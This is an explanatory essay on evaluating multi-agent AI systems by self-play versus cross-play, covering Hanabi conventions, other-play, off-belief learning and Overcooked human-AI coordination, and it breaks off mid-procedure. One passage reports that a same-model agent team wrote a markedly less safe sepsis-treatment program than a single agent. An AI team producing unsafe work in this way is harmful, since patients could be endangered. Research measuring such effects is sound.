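# Testing AI agents against copies of themselves as a stand-in for mixed populations

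## What a test against copies measures

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions in an environment, such as a game, a codebase or a market. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and the outcome then depends on what all of them do. To learn in advance how an agent will behave in a group, a developer has to test it with other agents. Often every agent in the test is an instance of the same model, which makes it a *test against copies*. After release, the agent may meet agents built by other companies, which may act differently from its copies.

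The practice is common in research on large language models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, call success among copies "a common criterion" in multi-agent benchmarks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave programming jobs to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten agents, again all running on the same model, exchange pieces of information that they needed to finish their tasks. There was no penalty for sending a piece. The eight models tested completed between 6% and 79% of the tasks that perfect play would complete.

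Groups like these are *same-model teams*. A *mixed team* has agents that run on several different models.

### Self-play as training and as a test

Researchers use "self-play" for both a training method and a testing method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the training method, in which an agent repeatedly plays a game as both players and improves both sides' *policy*, the rule for choosing an action from what the agent has observed. Computers reached superhuman play in Go and poker through *self-play training*.

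In a test against copies, the tester fills every seat with the same policy, which does not learn during the test. The result is the agent's *self-play score*. The alternative, *cross-play*, pairs agents with separate origins and yields a *cross-play score*.

A model can be tested against copies of itself or against other models, however it was trained. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains language models through self-play on bargaining and a very small version of poker, then scores them in cross-play, with 128 games for each pairing. Yadav and colleagues tested commercial models against copies of themselves without training them on the exchange game.

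A self-play score means little unless the tester explains exactly what was identical, because what counts as a copy varies. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) count two instances of a language model with the same prompt but different roles as self-play when the model picks each move during the game. When the model instead writes a program in advance that plays all the roles, the self-play score is what that one program earns. A second program from the same model may not work well with the first. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) defines a copy more narrowly still, treating agents from one training recipe as different if their training began from different random seeds.

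### One entry in a table of payoffs

Suppose a tester could pair every agent with every agent, including itself, and record the results in a square table M, where M(A,B) is agent A's average score with partner B. If the two agents in a pair have different roles, the tester can average over both ways of assigning them, as Hayler and colleagues do. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and a test of A against copies of itself measures only one of these, M(A,A).

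Deployment draws on the whole row. A deployed agent meets a *mixed population*: a set of different agents in some actual proportions. Such populations already exist. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, point to Slack Code, a product that brings Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot into channels where a whole human team works, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments on groups of Claude agents, concedes that agents in the wild presumably won't all be Claudes. Write w(j) for the share of A's partners that are of type j, so that the shares add up to 1. Agent A can then expect to earn

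V(A) = Σⱼ w(j) · M(A,j)

Estimating the shares is a hard problem of its own, but the formula holds whatever they are.

The error of the test is the self-play score minus V(A). Because the shares add up to 1, M(A,A) is the same as Σⱼ w(j) · M(A,A), and subtracting term by term gives

M(A,A) − V(A) = Σⱼ w(j) · [M(A,A) − M(A,j)]

The term for j = A is zero, so only the partners that are not copies contribute. Each one adds its share times the difference it makes to A's earnings.

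Three hypothetical agents, A, B and C, play a cooperative game in which both partners receive the same payoff. Copies of A make up 20% of the population, B 50% and C 30%.

| Agent | With A | With B | With C | Self-play score | V | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6.1 | +3.9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

For A the error is 0.5 × (10 − 4) + 0.3 × (10 − 7) = 3.9. The test overestimates how well A would do in this population and underestimates the other two. It also ranks the agents incorrectly, because A easily scores highest among copies but C is the best agent to send into this population. If all three errors were equal, the ranking would be correct, and the test would be good enough for a developer who only wanted to choose between two versions of an agent.

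The error shrinks as copies make up more of A's partners, and it reaches zero when every partner is a copy, since w(A) is then 1 and the other shares are 0. If copies made up 90% of A's partners, with B and C at 5% each, the error would fall from 3.9 to 0.45. The error is also zero when an agent does equally well with every partner. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports a result close to this case. In its tests of all 25 pairings of five separately trained driving agents, the cross-play results stay within the normal spread of the self-play results. All five agents came from one training recipe, though, so the finding is weak evidence about cars from rival companies.

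### Why the error can go either way

Positive errors often come from *conventions*, which are ways of acting or signalling that work only if the partner follows them too, like driving on the left. Copies tend to share conventions that strangers may not follow.

The error can be negative because the strangers are better at the task. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports on language models that played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players scored between those averages, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. For the same mixed games, self-play scores therefore overestimated the result for Grok 3 Mini and underestimated it for o4-mini. The sign of the error can also depend on what the tester measures.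 Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) that mixed teams did worse on coordination but mostly better on ordinary tasks.

The gaps are much larger in competitive games. In *SocialGym* (2026), language models play games with hidden roles, including Werewolf, where a secret minority tries to outlast the majority. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games against copies of GPT-5-mini and 89% against other models. In a game that one side must lose, a model's score against copies of itself cannot measure its strength. The model plays both sides, so each game is both a win and a loss for it, and its average over the two sides is 50% however well it plays. The 37% reflects how the game is balanced and which side GPT-5-mini plays better.

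In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Whether a test against copies overstates or understates what an agent would earn in a mixed group then depends on the agent's own strategy. Huynh and colleagues use a game in which six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with some probability, assumed here to be 90%. Six copies of an agent that never pays miss the target, and each can expect to keep 4 units. With five partners who always pay 4, the same agent keeps all 40. Paying nothing is then its *best response*, the play that earns an agent the most given what the others do. An agent that pays 2 every round does better among copies, where it keeps 20 units, than beside five partners who never pay, where it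 can expect to keep only 2.

In a six-player game, "partner j" in the formula becomes a set of five partners. Huynh and colleagues calculate how often each mix of players would occur if groups were formed at random, and use those frequencies to average an agent's payoff over the mixes. A test against copies covers only the case where every partner is a copy, which is much rarer with six players than with two. In a population of 30 agents, half of them copies of A, an A agent in a two-player game meets a copy about 48% of the time. In a six-player game, all five of its partners are copies less than 2% of the time.

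Huynh and colleagues also argue that an agent that weighs the stakes and an agent that follows a fixed rule can play identically when each faces only copies of itself. Even with an accurate M(A,A), the developer can't tell which kind of agent they have built, and the difference matters once the agent plays with agents that aren't its copies.

### The case for testing against copies

The most obvious reason to test agents against copies of themselves is that it costs less. Thirteen models can form 13 same-model teams of three, but 442 mixed ones. Huynh and colleagues played 1,500 games to mix five models two at a time at three levels of risk, while same-model games at those levels numbered 150. Hayler and colleagues tested the agents that choose move by move against copies in all nine of their games but in cross-play in only one, and they give cost as the reason.

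Tests against copies are also easier to repeat. A rival's model can change or be withdrawn, and an earlier cross-play score may then be impossible to reproduce. Copies remain available as long as the model does, and the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to use them. Cross-play requires *held-out partners*, meaning test partners that played no part in the agent's training or tuning, and the most relevant ones may be models that competitors have not yet released. Software can also limit cross-play. The program that Srinivasan and colleagues wrote to run their teams works directly only with Anthropic's agent toolkit, although they supply a template for adding others.

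Testing against copies also has a scientific reason, which seems to me unrelated to budgets, because some questions require that the model stay the same.

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know whether a team of agents behaves less safely than a single agent. Only a team whose members all run the same model isolates the effect of teamwork. On the sepsis job, a team of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than one Mythos Preview agent working alone. If the team had mixed several models, a weaker member could have explained the drop.

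Sometimes an agent will in fact work only with copies of itself. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both now ship products in which a lead agent starts subagents, gives each part of the task and assembles the results. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, all on an early version of the same Claude model, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. For a team like that, w(A) is 1, and a test against copies is the right one if the copies have the same roles, tools and instructions as the agents in the real team.

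Hayler and colleagues suggest another reason to take self-play scores seriously, which is that providers may tune their models to work well with their own instances. Some evidence supports this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, with rewards for good results, parallel work and finished subtasks. A job listing, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents*, mentions a team that uses finetuning and other methods to make Claude coordinate with groups of other agents, but does not specify whose agents those are. Such tuning makes a test against copies more informative about a provider's own teams. It may also increase the test's error for other populations, because it can raise M(A,A) without changing the rest of the row.

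### Ad hoc teamwork

Researchers studied cooperation with strangers before language-model agents existed. Most early work on teams of programs or robots assumed that the designers could agree in advance how the members would coordinate. Teams at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, called these plans locker room agreements. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that could work well without them, alongside teammates it had never met. They compared this to pick-up soccer, where a good player joins strangers, perhaps without a common language, and soon works out whether to take the centre of the field or a supporting role. They expected the need for such agents to grow as more agents stayed in use after their makers could no longer change them, as old COBOL programs had before the year 2000.

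They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester draws a task and a team from a pool of possible teammates, keeping only teams that can reach some minimum result. The tester then removes one member at random, and each candidate fills that place in turn with the same teammates. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc player. This procedure effectively estimates V(A), using random draws from the pool in place of real market shares.

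An early theoretical study by Stone and Kraus shows that adapting to a given teammate can mean teaching it. Two agents, a teacher and a learner, take turns at a slot machine with three arms. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and may pull any of them. The learner doesn't know these averages and can pull only the two worse arms. Alone, the teacher would always pull the best arm, but with the learner it may do better to pull a worse one so that the learner can see what that arm pays. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, later examined teaching and leading in two-player teams.

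Ten years after the original challenge, Hu and colleagues studied a related but stricter problem, *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent must cooperate with a new partner without practising or agreeing on anything beforehand. An ad hoc teammate can usually learn about its partners as they play, whereas a zero-shot agent's policy is already fixed when the partners meet. However, Hu and colleagues let the agent assume that its partner's designers also prepared for strangers. An agent could do well under that assumption and still play badly with an old robot whose builders never planned for it to work with strangers.

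## How agents trained with themselves settle on private conventions

Zero-shot coordination can fail even in a game with almost nothing to learn. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They receive the lever's reward if they both pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The strangers share no labels for the levers, so the 0.9 lever is the only one they can both single out. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the other nine.

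### Why separate training runs choose different levers

At the start of self-play training, an agent pulls every lever about 10% of the time, with small accidental differences. The partner follows the same policy, so pulling lever i earns r(i) · p(i) on average, where r(i) is the lever's reward and p(i) is the probability that each agent pulls it.

Suppose the agent starts out pulling lever 3 with probability 10.2% and each of the others with probability near 10%. Pulling lever 3 then earns 0.102 on average, compared with about 0.100 for another of the nine and about 0.090 for the odd lever. Training shifts probability towards whatever earns more, so the agent pulls lever 3 more often. Its partner is the same agent and does the same, which raises the average reward for lever 3 further, until both players always pull it. Training would settle on the odd lever only if the agent started out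 more than 11% likelier to pull it than any of the nine, because that lever pays a lower reward.

The agent now scores 1 with itself, the maximum. A second developer runs the same program from a different random starting point. This time lever 7 has the small early lead, and the resulting agent also scores 1 with itself. Two agents trained separately in this way pull the same lever one time in nine, so their expected score together is about 0.11. The self-play score is 0.89 higher than that, and more training would not close the gap because each agent already plays perfectly with its own copy.

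Two agents that both pull the odd lever earn 0.9, whether or not they trained together. An agent that pulls it with a self-play partner earns nothing, because that partner pulls one of the other nine. As Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the best response to a population of self-play agents is still to pull one of the nine, on the chance that the partner pulls the same one.

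Mismatched conventions can also do harm. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Self-play agents earn 2 with themselves but average 0 with agents from other runs, where choosing the third action would have earned them 1.

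### Hanabi

Most of the measurements come from Hanabi, where conventions are far richer than the choice of a lever. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only their partner's cards.

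On a turn, a player does one of three things:

- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit any stack;
- discards a card, which recovers a hint token;
- spends one of eight hint tokens to name a colour or a rank, which points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.

The game ends when the team loses its third life, and under the usual rule its score is then zero.

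A hint has a literal meaning, such as "these two cards are green", but players can agree on an additional one. If they hint a colour only when a card of that colour can be played at once, "green" also means "play it". Hint tokens are scarce, so the extra meaning is valuable, and agents that practise only with themselves can settle on any extra meaning.

Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi self-play, and trained four versions of it. In some, the agent had the extra task of predicting whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Some used other-play, their own remedy for private conventions. They trained 12 agents per version, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. They paired every agent with each of the other 11 from the same version, in both seating orders, and ran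 10,000 games per pairing.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. A developer who tested only against copies of the same agent would have had no reason to prefer one version over another.

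To find the conventions behind these numbers, the researchers recorded how often each hint led to each reply over 1,000 self-play games. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Neither meaning is related to the colour named. Each convention works when an agent plays with copies of itself, but the team quickly loses its lives when these two agents play together.

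### Other-play

Other-play attacks the choice between equivalent options directly. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling that changes nothing that matters. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is one, and so is renaming Hanabi's colours, of which there are 120 possible orders. Ordinary self-play training looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the score when both players use π. Other-play maximises

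average over symmetries φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. In practice, the program draws a random relabelling for each player at the start of every training game. What one player sees as red, the other may see as blue. The rest of the training stays as it was, so other-play can be added to almost any self-play method.

In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so it scores 0.11 on average. Relabelling never moves the odd lever, because it is the only one with a reward of 0.9, so training leads the agent to always pull it. In Hanabi, a code like "red means discard your first card" fails during training because the partner often sees a different colour. Ranks can't be swapped this way, since a 1 must be played before a 2, so conventions about ranks survive.

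Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and lowered its self-play score by 0.04 points. It worked best with the simplest network design, where the agents cooperated almost perfectly. Agents with larger networks still developed different strategies. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so it still works when the colours are relabelled, but an unfamiliar partner has no way to guess it.

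Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. Pairs with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for pairs with the self-play agent. In this test, pairs that lost all their lives kept the points they had already made. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Cross-play with those agents therefore predicted its score with people better than self-play did, but still poorly.

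### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it leaves alone any convention that respects them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, proposed a method that needs no list. The agent reads its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed, known policy, π₀, whatever the partner's real reasons were. It assumes that all future moves will come from the policy it is now learning, π₁. If h is what the agent has seen so far, the value of an action a is

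Q(a | h) = average, over the states s that π₀ could have led to given h, of [reward for a in s + value of continuing with π₁]

and the agent chooses actions with higher values more often.

For Hanabi the procedure runs as follows:

1. Let π₀ choose at random among the legal moves.
2. Train a second network, the belief model, on games played by π₀. It learns to estimate a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen.
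3. During training, whenever the agent picks a move, draw a plausible hand from the belief model and make the move in that imagined game. Let a partner who follows the current π₁ reply, and use the result as the learning target.
4. When π₁ stops improving, put it in the place of π₀ and start again. The first round gives level 1, the second gives level 2, and so on.

Suppose a training run drifts towards using "red" to mean "discard your first card". The receiver's imagined hands come from a model in which hints are random, so a red hint shows only which cards are red. Discarding the first card in those hands is no better than before the hint, so the receiver doesn't learn the habit and the sender gains nothing by using the code. True information is still useful, because the agent expects a competent partner who will act on it. An agent trained only to do its best beside a random partner would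 not have this reason to give hints.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ in games of limited length where players take turns. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where no choices remain. The value of each earlier move depends only on the fixed beliefs and on later moves that the proof has already determined, so chance does not affect the result.

Separate runs of off-belief learning can agree on a policy that scores poorly. To apply the method to the lever game, a developer has to let one player choose first and hide that choice from the second. The second player assumes the first move was random, so it has no reason to prefer any of the nine better levers and spreads its choices over them. The first player expects this and does the same. Separate runs agree perfectly on this policy, which scores about 0.11. Other-play solves the lever game, but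 off-belief learning does better at Hanabi.

At level 1 the agents play almost without conventions. More than 60% of the cards they play are ones whose colour and rank they know. Conventions return at the higher levels, but each run derives them from the same starting point. A level 1 agent hints colour first in some situations and rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a playable card. The level 2 belief model learns this pattern, so the level 2 agent can infer which card to play from which hint its partner chose.

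*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much Hanabi players learn from hints beyond their literal content. The gap is the average chance that a played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, minus the actual failure rate. A player who gets only literal information from a partner should show a gap of about zero. The gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points across five levels of off-belief agents, and was 26.2 points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. A positive gap shows that the hints carried more than their literal content, but it doesn't prove that a convention is at work, since a partner who simply hints playable cards also produces a positive gap.

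### What robustness costs

For three-player games, Hu and colleagues (2021) ran each method ten times, and each cross-play game combined agents from three different runs. Clone Bot, in the last column, is an agent trained to imitate people's recorded games.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
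| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

The level 1 agent, which does without conventions, scores 3.46 points less than the other-play agent when each plays with itself, but 3.05 points more when each plays with strangers. Which one scores higher overall depends on how often copies meet. If a share w of games are among copies and the rest are among three separate runs of the same method, other-play averages 17.36 + 6.62w and level 1 averages 20.41 + 0.11w, so other-play scores higher once copies make up more than 47% of games. Level 4 scores only 0.60 points less than other-play in self-play, so other-play beats it only when copies make up more than 90% of games.

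Each level also adds computing time, because it needs its own belief model and its own training. The gains from higher levels are smaller with partners trained by other methods. Level 4 beats level 1 by 2.61 points in cross-play but by only 0.78 with Clone Bot, where level 2 does slightly better than either.

### When other-play leaves a tie

The original argument for other-play relied on the assumption that only one policy would maximise its objective. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with two levers and two rounds to show that this can be false. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

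Nothing distinguishes the levers, so both players have to choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. After a match, they can both repeat the lever they pulled or both switch to the other, and either rule guarantees a match in the second round. If they fail to match in the first round, they choose at random again. Each rule has an expected score of 0.5 when both players follow it, so other-play gives no basis for choosing between them. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they will always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first. Their expected score is then −0.5, which is worse than pulling levers at random in both rounds.

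Relabelling the levers can't separate the two rules, because each symmetry applies to the whole game, so "repeat" still means "repeat" after the levers change names. In the experiments, both rules appeared across separate other-play runs.

SAD agents trained with other-play score more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties may explain part of this gap. Later results with Hanabi agents fit this explanation. If the red stack stands at 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3, a player can point it out by hinting "3" or by hinting "red". Other-play agents nearly always settle on hinting ranks, but one of the 12 original runs settled on colours. Hu and colleagues (2021) built a partner of each kind and paired both with other-play agents. The agents averaged 22.81 points with the rank partner, which was itself one of the other-play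 runs, and 4.05 with the colour partner. This kind of mismatch can occur even if the two styles are not exactly tied, as long as training sometimes ends in one and sometimes in the other.

To break such ties, Treutlein and colleagues have every developer train several other-play agents, score them with the same fixed, randomly generated function, and keep the agent with the highest score. With up to 32 candidates per developer, this brought cross-play scores close to the best possible in two small games. They also prove that this method is the optimal solution to the problem Hu and colleagues posed, in which developers may agree on a training algorithm but not on labels.

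Treutlein and colleagues still don't regard it as a satisfactory answer. If developers can agree in advance on an arbitrary scoring function, they have agreed on a convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. The researchers conclude that the problem needs a different definition, in which developers are free to share general ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Some tie-breakers also seem less arbitrary than others. For example, many people would find "repeat what worked" more natural than "switch".

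### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners today

Two-player Hanabi is close to solved for partners from separate runs of the same method. One route to this was *k-level reasoning*, which had failed before. The first agent learns to play with a random partner, the second learns to play with the first, and so on. Hu and colleagues (2020) trained ten levels one after another and never got above 6.87 in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained five levels at the same time and reached 22.14. Because the partner one level down keeps changing during training, an agent can't build its play around that partner's quirks. Training one more agent to play well with all the levels raised the score to 23.29. This approach needs neither a list of symmetries nor the imagined games used in off-belief learning.

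Forkel and colleagues went further by raising the coefficient for *entropy regularisation*, a setting in most training programs that adds a small bonus to an agent's reward for keeping its choices random. A large bonus evens out the small early leads that decide which lever the agents settle on. They prove that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus makes every run reach the same policy, whatever its starting point. That policy may be too random to score well, so after training the agent always takes the action it rates most likely.

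The scores below are for one network design, with four runs per setting, or five runs when there are five players. The small bonus is 0.01, and the large bonus is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
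| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design raised the three-player cross-play score to 24.55 and the five-player score to 23.59. With up to four players, agents can therefore be made robust to partners from other runs while losing less than 0.3 points in self-play, which means that much of the self-play loss under earlier methods was avoidable.

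This method doesn't work everywhere. In a game where agents score 3 for matching on either of two actions and 2 for matching on a third, a large bonus leaves them choosing evenly between the first two. They then average 1.5, although they would always score 2 if both chose the third. The lever game has the same structure. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play.

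All these cross-play scores come from researchers who ran the same program several times, whereas real strangers would have written different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether that matters. They made 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning schedule, trained eight agents with each, and kept the 11 versions that played Yokai competently. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired with agents from the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different one. Small differences in code therefore seem harmless, at least for this method in this game. The test doesn't cover developers who choose different methods.

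Partners that play like people are harder to build. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained simulated human players on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website. These players first learned to imitate the recorded moves, then improved through self-play with a penalty for playing unlike humans. The organisers keep them on their own server so that nobody can train against them, and each entrant registers in advance for 1,000 games.

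In the two-player game, the stand-ins averaged 22.76 points among themselves. Off-belief learning at level 4 came close, with 21.04, although it was trained without human games. Other-play averaged 13.91 and an ordinary self-play agent 10.16. The other-play agent's median was 19, so its typical game went fairly well, but many failures pulled down the average. An agent trained to play with a model that imitated the 1,858 two-player human games released by the organisers scored 19.41, so human data on that scale helped less than a good method of avoiding private codes.

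The three-player results were weaker. The stand-ins scored 20.86 among themselves, and the best entrant, the language model DeepSeek-R1, scored 14.62 over only 100 games. Off-belief learning was missing because the organisers had no trained three-player agents to enter. Language models have their own conventions in Hanabi. In one game that Hayler and colleagues reproduce, GPT 5.2 played a useless card because it treated every card Gemini 3 Pro had hinted as playable.

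The stand-ins also represent a particular community, the people on that website, who follow a published set of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues still regard games with real people as the ultimate check. Older records of such games show how much the results depend on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three hand-written programs. Based on the literal content of the hints, the cards people chose had a 38% to 41% chance of failure with all three programs. Their plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with a program that gave informative hints without regard to how a person would read them, and 14.4% of the time with the better of two programs that chose hints for the action they would suggest.

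## Situations and partners missing from self-play training

An agent trained by self-play can also fail with a stranger even when no convention is involved. Self-play improves an agent's choices only in the situations that two copies of it create together. A partner with different habits can create a situation that never came up in training, and the agent's next move may be little better than a guess, however well it plays with its copies.

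Most evidence on this problem comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to test how well agents work with people. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both players can see everything, unlike in Hanabi.

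One kitchen, called Asymmetric Advantages, has two pots. The self-play agents learned to use only the top one, and a game with a person could then go as follows:

1. The top pot holds a soup, and the agent waits for its partner to deliver it.
2. The person carries onions to the bottom pot instead.
3. The agent goes on waiting. Its copies never used the bottom pot, so it has had no practice with a partner who does.

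A cook who could handle any state of the kitchen would deliver the waiting soup or help with the second pot, without having to work out the person's plan.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the games into two sets and trained a network on each set to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a training partner for new agents and the other, which they called the proxy human, in place of a person in the tests.

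Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the proxy human. They struggled to match even the first imitator's score when paired with the same proxy. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because a clumsy partner limits what any team can score. But the proxy's clumsiness can't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained with the proxy itself did much better. Agents trained with the first imitator came closer to that agent's score than self-play agents did.

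The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents trained with the imitator beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched them in the other two. The advantage was statistically significant (p = .01) after the researchers removed games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, it was just short of significant (p = .06).

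The difference was smaller with people than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. In one kitchen, self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way. People learned to step aside, which the proxy human in the simulation couldn't learn to do.

Carroll and colleagues considered unfamiliar states as a rival explanation for their results. The imitator plays more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely to be the main reason, because agents trained in a population of three had the same trouble as self-play agents. So did a planning program that recalculated the best plan for both cooks after every move, even though no state is unfamiliar to such a program.

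Neither result rules out the explanation. Agents that train together tend to end up playing alike, so a population of three may add little variety. The planner seems to have failed because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible, which is a separate problem. Carroll and colleagues left the question open and suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play then works better.

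### Training with weaker partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced *Fictitious Co-Play*, a training method that needs no recordings of people. The developer first trains 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saves three versions of each: one before any training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved partners, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them. The partners differ in habits because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they were saved at different points in training.

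The researchers paired each agent with held-out partners and measured deliveries per game, averaged over five kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 10.6 deliveries with a network that imitated people and 8.6 with untrained partners. An otherwise identical agent that had trained only with the finished versions of the 32 partners averaged 4.7 and 1.0, respectively. Varying the network designs of the finished partners recovered only part of the loss, raising these averages to 7.0 and 3.2.

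Both agents had trained with 32 partners that formed their habits separately, so a range of conventions was not enough. The unskilled partners made the larger difference. Unskilled partners do things that experts don't, such as standing still for long periods. People also moved rarely in these games, and self-play agents would have seen very little of this in training.

A study with 114 people gave the same ranking. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing selection of agents. Teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered the most soup, ahead of teams with self-play agents and teams with agents trained on human data. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent divided its work almost evenly between them, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

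### Separating unfamiliar states from clashing conventions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether unfamiliar states or conventions cause the failures. They first isolated the problem in a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal, so he can always be right without any agreement with Alice.

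Ten pairs of agents, each made up of an Alice and a Bob, trained by self-play but failed when the researchers swapped partners between pairs. Each Bob had learned what to say only for the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

For Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten with this addition:

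1. Let every pair of agents play together, and save every tenth state of their games in a shared pool.
2. Continue each agent's self-play training, but start every game from a state drawn at random from the pool.
3. Repeat this ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

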